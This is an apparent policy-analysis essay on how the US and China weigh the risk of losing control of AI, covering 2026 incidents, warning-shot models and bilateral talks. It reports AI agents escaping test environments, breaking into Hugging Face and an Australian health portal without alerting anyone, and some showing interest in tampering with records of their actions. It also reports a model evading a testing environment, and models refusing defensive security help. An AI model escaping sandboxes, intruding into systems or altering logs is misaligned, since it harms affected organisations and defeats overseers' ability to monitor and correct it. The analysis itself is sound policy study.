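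The most persuasive evidence that China's government fears losing control of AI would be a binding rule on what laboratories do before they release a model, especially on automated AI research, that visibly delayed a leading Chinese company. A frank official account of an accident in a Chinese laboratory would also count, because it would embarrass the government. Analysts should be more doubtful if state-backed laboratories were exempt from the rules, or if Beijing demanded chips in return for precautions that a frightened government would take anyway. In the United States, a president signing a binding safety law over the companies' objections would be good evidence of concern. A task force that ended without new duties or money for testing would be evidence against it.

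Some of this evidence is hard to get without direct contact. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who values talks because they show where China is going with AI, and who also mentions learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them a reason to send delegates who know very little.

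How much evidence an analyst needs depends on the cost of being wrong. A state that trusts a false fear may slow down, or leave its data centres exposed, while its rival takes the lead. A state that dismisses a real fear may miss a deal that both would have kept, or start an experiment that its rival regards as intolerable and attacks. Suppose that a response to the rival's stated fear costs F if the fear is false and saves R if it is real. The response is worthwhile if the chance that the fear is real is above

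F / (F + R).

In an invented example, giving a rival notice before a risky experiment might do 5 units of harm if the rival's fear is feigned and prevent 45 if it is sincere, so notice is worthwhile when the chance of sincerity is above 10%. Agreeing not to protect data centres might do 60 units of harm if the fear is feigned and prevent 40 if it is sincere, so that chance must be above 60%. An analyst who puts the chance at 36% after one alarmed speech should recommend the notice but not the agreement. If the rival then adopts a burdensome rule and the estimate rises to 68%, both are worthwhile.

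In 1983, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, knew that Soviet aircraft were on alert and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". He had received no guidance about what Soviet leaders might be thinking, and he later said he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known more. Doing nothing would have done little harm if the Soviet alert was a bluff, whereas a matching American alert could have confirmed Soviet fears if they were real.

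## Whether AI accidents close or widen the gap

A single AI accident can leave two governments further apart on the risk of losing control, because they start from different estimates and one may blame the accident on the other's carelessness. Some people expect a warning shot, a serious but survivable accident that shows a larger danger, to bring governments together because both would see the same evidence. That is reasonable if there is enough evidence and both interpret it the same way.

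### How one accident can widen the gap

In the earlier example of the American and Chinese officials, evidence widened the gap before closing it. The same happens in a second invented case. One government puts the chance that an AI race would end in disaster at 30%, and the other puts it at 5%. Then an accident happens that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Their estimates rise to 63% and 17%, and the gap grows from 25 to 46 percentage points.

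Suppose the second government thinks careless foreign engineers would probably have had this accident anyway. It judges the accident only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so its estimate of the chance that the danger is real rises to just 6%. It might even find the accident reassuring if the engineers contained it quickly.

| How the second government reads the accident | Ratio | Its new estimate | Gap in points | Such accidents needed to reach 30% |
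|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the first government does | 4 | 17% | 46 | 2 |
| Mostly as foreign carelessness | 1.2 | 6% | 57 | 12 |
| As a sign that engineers can cope | 0.8 | 4% | 59 | No number is enough |

The size of the gap may matter less than whether the sceptical government becomes worried enough to act differently. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, with the same values as before and a disaster 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, a state level with its rival will pause if its rival does, provided it puts the risk above about 11%. The first government, at 30%, pauses whatever its rival does. The second races at 5% and would still race at 6%, but at 17% it would pause too, and the race would stop even though the two governments' disagreement had grown.

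### The alarm over Mythos

Mythos was more a display of ability than an accident, though Anthropic thought it dangerous enough to keep from the public. In May 2026, shortly before Trump's state visit to Beijing, the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters, "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter." Jake Sullivan said the administration had shown little interest in such talks until the previous few weeks.

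The administration also took action. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jordan Schneider describes Trump taking Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, offline. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the new arrangements "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". These restrictions cost American companies money, which is good evidence that the administration's alarm was real, though it was mostly about misuse.

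The Chinese reaction is harder to interpret. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September that American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He has also warned about runaway AI, but a minister who thought it impossible could have written the same sentence about a rival's new weapon. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He said they despaired of catching up because they lacked computing power.

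Mythos therefore seems to have brought the two governments closer to agreeing that AI will soon be very powerful, but it gave neither much evidence about whether people could control such a system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in was closer to a loss of control. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents when hundreds of them, without being told to, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the agents alerted a person, and the research group METR found that at least a fifth were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

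OpenAI admitted its agents' part on 21 July, but officials in Washington and Beijing spent the next two days arguing about the Chinese company Moonshot. On 22 July, the American technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing from Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. The next day, Lin Jian of the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China opposed using technology as a political tool. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) remarks that the two governments were arguing about whose models people should use in a week when the important news was what a model had done.

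Much of the comment on the break-in concerned a side issue, the refusal of leading American models to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. They refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, instead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that limiting American models only made them less competitive (Fortune, 2026). A Global Times article, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), quoted the Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing, who saw structural flaws in America's closed approach and a lesson in favour of openness.

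Sacks used the Chinese model's role in containing the attack to argue for fewer limits on American models, and Chen used it to argue for more respect for Chinese ones. Neither argument addresses why the agents attacked. The evidence for the model's role was also weaker than the headlines suggested. A Hugging Face manager said the model had helped contain the attack very quickly, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the investigators' reports closely and found no evidence that open models had provided much defence during the attack.

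State-run accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model", which roughly fits the reading that blames accidents on foreign carelessness. ChinaTalk cautions that Chinese media often give stories a patriotic slant because it sells, so the hashtag may not reflect instructions from Beijing. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, was more sober, reporting that safety research could no longer avoid the question of how to stop groups of agents from amplifying risk together.

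Chinese regulators also seemed to take a broader lesson. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that get past test environments and attack real systems. Her description fits the Hugging Face break-in, and in CNA's account she did not limit the warning to American models. The concern predates the break-in. In May, the regulator and two other government bodies had named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Activity increased after July. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI laws, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and by September China was drafting a compulsory safety standard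 for agents.

Wang may have had a Chinese model in mind too. On 7 August, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that an American security firm had found that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government testing environment. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about it. According to CNA's account of his September article, Chen Yixin names American models as a danger but no Chinese ones.

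Two months after the break-in, the U.S. president called fears about AI a hoax. At his September meeting with Xi, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### The breach in Australia

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have commented publicly on this breach. The closest comment is a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He hoped that talks with China, and the incident channel that the two governments had agreed in September, would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

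Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A government that mistook an accident for an attack would think its rival more hostile without becoming more worried about runaway AI. Under the test for threats of sabotage, fear of domination alone can be enough to make a state act, so the mistake could make sabotage more likely without making anyone more careful.

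### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an accident that convinced both governments of the risk would probably not slow them. His examples of warning shots include a worldwide market crash set off by a trading agent, and a power-grid AI that cuts off hospitals to balance the load. Such an event would raise a government's estimate of the harm a disaster would do, but in his endgame a higher estimate either has no effect or, through the saviour premium, hastens deployment. Tan makes an exception for an accident bad enough to frighten governments into adopting his deposits or sharing the prize.

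But an accident also gives governments evidence about π, the chance that an AGI would be safe, and π does not cancel out. In Tan's formula, a lower π raises the value the prize must reach before a state deploys, though Tan does not discuss this effect in his account of warning shots. Suppose deployment costs 10 and a state at first thinks each project has a 90% chance of producing a safe AGI. An accident then lowers that estimate to 60% for one or both projects. The table gives the value the prize must reach before the state deploys.

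| Project that the accident discredits | State that would lose 100 in a disaster | State that thinks it would lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Only the rival's | Below 0 | 11.1 |
| Both | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Only its own | 66.7 | 16.7 |

If the accident discredits only the rival, the saviour premium makes the concerned state deploy regardless of how much the AGI is worth. If it discredits only the state's own project, the state waits for a prize six times as large as it required before. Even a state with no fear of disaster waits somewhat longer when it doubts its own project, because an AGI that disobeys does not deliver the prize. A government that fears disaster at all and blames the accident on foreign carelessness may therefore fail to learn from it and even speed up.

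The same event can also change how much governments value AGI. Suppose a state valued AGI at 10, too little to deploy. After an accident, it trusts both projects only 60%, but it also sees how powerful AI has become and now values AGI at 20. That is above the new threshold of 16.7, so the state deploys. Mythos may have had a similar effect on people in both countries who had doubted that AI would be decisive.

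Tan's result also holds only for the endgame. The RAND model describes an earlier stage. With the same invented values as before, an accident at that stage would make mutual restraint possible if it led both countries to raise their estimates of a catastrophe's harm from 1 to 3, but it would change nothing if only one country raised its estimate.

### Chernobyl and Gorbachev

People who expect a warning shot sometimes call it AI's "Chernobyl moment". The reactor explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had a well-documented effect on the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Seven years earlier, Soviet commentators had largely blamed the American accident at Three Mile Island on private companies' pursuit of profit, an explanation they could not use for Chernobyl.

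Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said nothing on television about the 1986 Chernobyl accident for eighteen days. When he did speak, he accused Western governments and newspapers of exploiting it to attack his country. But he also presented the accident as a warning about nuclear war, extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing, and offered to meet Reagan to discuss a test ban. That summer, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually frank account of the explosion. By September, governments had agreed on a convention requiring states to notify one another quickly of nuclear accidents that might cross borders. Twenty years later, Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes, and that a single large Soviet missile could hold a hundred Chernobyls.

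Gorbachev already took the nuclear danger seriously before Chernobyl. He had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and in January 1986 he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The accident strengthened his belief. It also damaged his confidence in his own officials, as no accident at an American plant could have, because Chernobyl's managers had at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact.

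The Chernobyl accident had much less effect in Washington. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. American engineers correctly pointed out that their reactors had strong containment buildings and the one at Chernobyl did not, but this difference also gave Americans a reason to learn little from the disaster.

### What makes an accident persuasive abroad

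An accident is harder to dismiss if it harms both countries. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl reached Sweden within two days, and Italian voters turned against nuclear power the following year. The AI incidents of 2026 harmed American companies and an Australian portal, and none is known to have done serious harm in China. That could change, because each country's models now run in the other's businesses. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February to a majority in September. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how an American model attacked an American company in July, and the company turned to a Chinese model for help. Shared harm will persuade a government of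 the risk only if it believes the harm was accidental.

Both sides also need to be able to examine what happened. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government announced anything, but the evidence of an AI accident is mostly in a company's private records. OpenAI and METR published their findings on Hugging Face in Chinese as well as English, which seems to have helped, since Science and Technology Daily drew heavily on them for its sober report. But both organizations are American, and a Chinese official who suspects that American warnings are a plot to hold China back has little reason to trust either. He would more readily believe Chinese engineers who had seen the records themselves. Kimi K3 is easier to examine because Moonshot published the model, so researchers in any country can test it.

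An accident in the sceptic's own systems should be the most persuasive, for the reason given in the table of thresholds. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly predicts that China will act only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy. However, the break-in at Hugging Face happened in American systems and did not persuade the American president. Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, which belonged to the Soviet state, OpenAI is a private company. An administration that treats a rogue agent as its maker's faulty product can blame the company without doubting its own ability to keep control. Chernobyl also did more harm, driving more than 100,000 people from their homes.

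China may soon have to decide how to handle a model as strong as Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, has said that China will have one before the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that China has built a regulatory system that can deal with this about as smoothly as a country can. In 2023, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules, but most of the testing since then has concerned political and social content. If regulators delayed a model this strong, they would probably do so more from fear of cyberattacks than from fear of losing control.

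## What happened when the two governments talked

The United States and China began official talks on AI after a summit in 2023. The talks lapsed when Biden left office, and alarm over Mythos in spring 2026 revived them. Since 2023, each government has at times sounded more worried than the other about runaway AI, so the talks give some evidence of how this difference affects bargaining. The evidence is fairly thin, because most of it comes from American officials, short official texts and remarks to reporters.

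### Woodside and Geneva

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting a channel between the two governments for AI emergencies, and they authorised talks for the following year.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and quickly turned to American export controls, which Beijing regards as an effort to hold China back.

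Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, gives two explanations. The first is that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The second is that they were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was coming, so warnings about loss of control seemed abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

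Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. If he is right, some of their indifference was a bargaining position. That position achieved little, since the talks produced no significant results on any subject, though Sullivan wrote in Mint that the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work.

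A Chinese account of the meeting is harder to find. *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions only that the two sides discussed AI risks and global governance, among other subjects. The Chinese delegates' reaction was arguably reasonable, however. If only American companies were racing to build AGI, a Chinese official could fairly ask why China should accept limits to prevent an American accident.

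### The statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan remarks that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who disagreed, yet the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He blames the delay on China's general scepticism about American proposals for reducing risk, and on Russia's opposition to similar language in international bodies, which meant that China would expose a difference with its partner by agreeing.

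Neither obstacle involved beliefs about AI. Suspicion alone apparently delayed a statement about a danger that both governments accepted, which suggests that better evidence about runaway AI would not have been enough to make the Geneva talks succeed.

The statement succeeded because Biden and Xi could both make it without having any view of superintelligence. It addressed the danger of a faulty machine starting a nuclear war, which a leader who thinks AI is an ordinary and rather unreliable technology has as much reason to fear as one who expects it to surpass people. It also required nothing of AI laboratories. For the same reasons, it did little to reduce the risk of losing control. Neither government had been known to want a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons. Sullivan valued the statement mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal". He urged Trump's incoming team to continue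 the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested, and CCTV's history of the talks lists nothing for the next eighteen months.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers saw a winner-take-all race and gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI. Trump and Xi still agreed to start new talks, though Chow found in July that the governments had announced few details.

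The new talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman as saying the meeting was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the United States. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who also lead their countries' trade teams, chaired the talks.

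Later that month Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own version of what the two leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
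| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the American wording does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability.

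Neither text defines an incident. In comments to AFP published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

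It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV by early October that he understood it already was. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement he described covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA found it in none of the written statements released after the meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions AI safety risks and human control in general but no limits on military systems. The Czech article also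 raises the question of what human involvement would require, which could be a commander's approval of each strike or only of the operation as a whole.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal limits on superintelligence. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would take place.

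United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade consultations. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have published any result, and it is unclear whether the round took place.

### Agreeing on a narrower danger

Although the two governments disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, American and Chinese negotiators have mostly looked for dangers that both sides recognize. This is the only approach that has clearly produced agreements.

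| Agreement | Danger both had to accept | What it asks of AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | A machine starts a nuclear war | Nothing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A government mistakes an accident for an attack | Nothing yet, but reports of incidents if it is to work |
| Military decisions, November 2026 (Bessent's account) | AI starts a major operation by mistake | Nothing |
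| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The incident channel is the most useful of these for the problem of losing control. An official who thinks AI agents are just badly made software still needs to know whether an intrusion from the other country was deliberate, so each government can want the channel for its own reasons. The hotline between Moscow and Washington, which CCTV's report describes, is a comparable arrangement. Those two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, without having to agree about anything else, and the line opened that August.

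A hotline helps after an accident but does not make one less likely. Contact between the two governments would not stop a system that had permanently escaped control. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo describes might do more, because they would force governments to learn about their own companies' failures.

Exchanging methods for testing models is more ambitious. In a November column for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. A government worried only about hackers could accept many of the same tests as one worried about runaway AI, but it might see no point in the tests most directly relevant to losing control, which check whether a model hides its abilities or resists correction.

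### Paying with something else

A concerned state can also offer something unrelated in exchange for restraint, which negotiators call issue linkage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on risky AI research benefits the concerned state by 10 and hurts the unconcerned state by 4. If offered only the limit, the unconcerned state refuses. If the concerned state adds a tariff cut that hurts itself by 3 and benefits its rival by 6, the concerned state gains 7 overall and the unconcerned state gains 2, so both should accept.

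Whether a deal is worthwhile depends on what the concerned side offers. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates raised export controls, so the obvious concession to China, the unconcerned side, would have been advanced chips. But chips would help China build more powerful AI. If a concerned United States thought this would add 8 to its expected losses from an accident or from Chinese domination, its total loss from the concession would be 11 and the deal would no longer be worthwhile.

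Tariffs and farm purchases do not have this drawback, and the 2026 talks gave negotiators a chance to use them. The first two summits of the year also produced a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports and an extension of the trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There is no public sign that either side traded any of this for a promise about AI. The tariff cuts apply in both directions, so they look like an ordinary exchange of trade concessions. The two governments may have put AI in the trade talks simply because He and Bessent were already meeting.

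The Chinese side still raises the subject of technology restrictions. An October commentary by China Economic Net, a state media site, welcomed the AI dialogue and argued that technological and trade barriers raise costs and leave less room for cooperation, a milder version of the complaint at Geneva.

But China did not make the removal of these barriers a condition for talking. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In 2024, the dispute over chips had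 pushed aside discussion of runaway AI. The change is some evidence that Beijing had come to want the talks for their own sake, though it gave up very little by agreeing to them.

China may also concede less for American chips than it once would have. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own.

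### Restraint from fear of domination

Under MAIM, governments with different beliefs have another possible basis for agreement, since each can fear domination by the other. If this fear had shaped the talks, we might expect warnings against particular projects, or promises to leave data centres open to inspection. The public accounts of the summits mention neither, although governments could have given such warnings in private.

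The American fear of falling behind has led to export controls, which try to slow China without its consent. They are a form of restraint based on fear of domination, but only the leading state can impose them, and they feed the suspicion that Sullivan blamed for the failure of American proposals. Their effect is also limited because, as Trump acknowledged, China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell any.

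Fear of domination may even have made the talks harder to start. Chan thinks Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident the United States was ahead. Trump announced joint guardrails the day after the Shenzhen meeting, but he also said that day, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A leader who believes that will probably accept guardrails only if they don't threaten his lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with Beijing while keeping its technological advantage.

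Nuclear diplomacy gives a similar reason for doubt. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The same article, in a newspaper the Chinese Communist Party controls, argues that negotiations among the three would be neither fair nor realistic for now because China's arsenal is so much smaller. China is also behind in AI and could make the same objection to any agreement that preserved the current ranking.

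### Whether the worried side paid

According to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article, talks on AI could repeat a pattern in which Beijing argues that it is behind and wins concessions. The article cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which led to agreements that Washington later regretted.

The AI talks have not followed this pattern so far. In 2024, the United States was the more worried side. It negotiated for more than a year to get a single statement, and none of the accounts of Geneva or Lima describes an American concession on chips in return. In 2026, Washington tightened its controls while it talked. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, Bessent's department, helped write the November rule on remote access.

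Although Xi was by then the leader who spoke more often about losing control, China seems to have conceded nothing of substance, and it continued to reject American calls for a slowdown. In exchange it got a dialogue, a channel whose status is uncertain, and Trump's unexplained promise of guardrails. Trump's change of tone between September and November would help Beijing if it lasts, but the talks may not have caused it. He was also facing a series of technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

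Neither side has given up much or gained much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The talks could still be useful for the information they provide. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that the two governments begin by telling each other how they see the risks and what they can do about them at home.

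Linking AI to trade has brought senior leaders and regular meetings to the dialogue, but it also ties it to disputes that have nothing to do with AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires. If they let it lapse, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.
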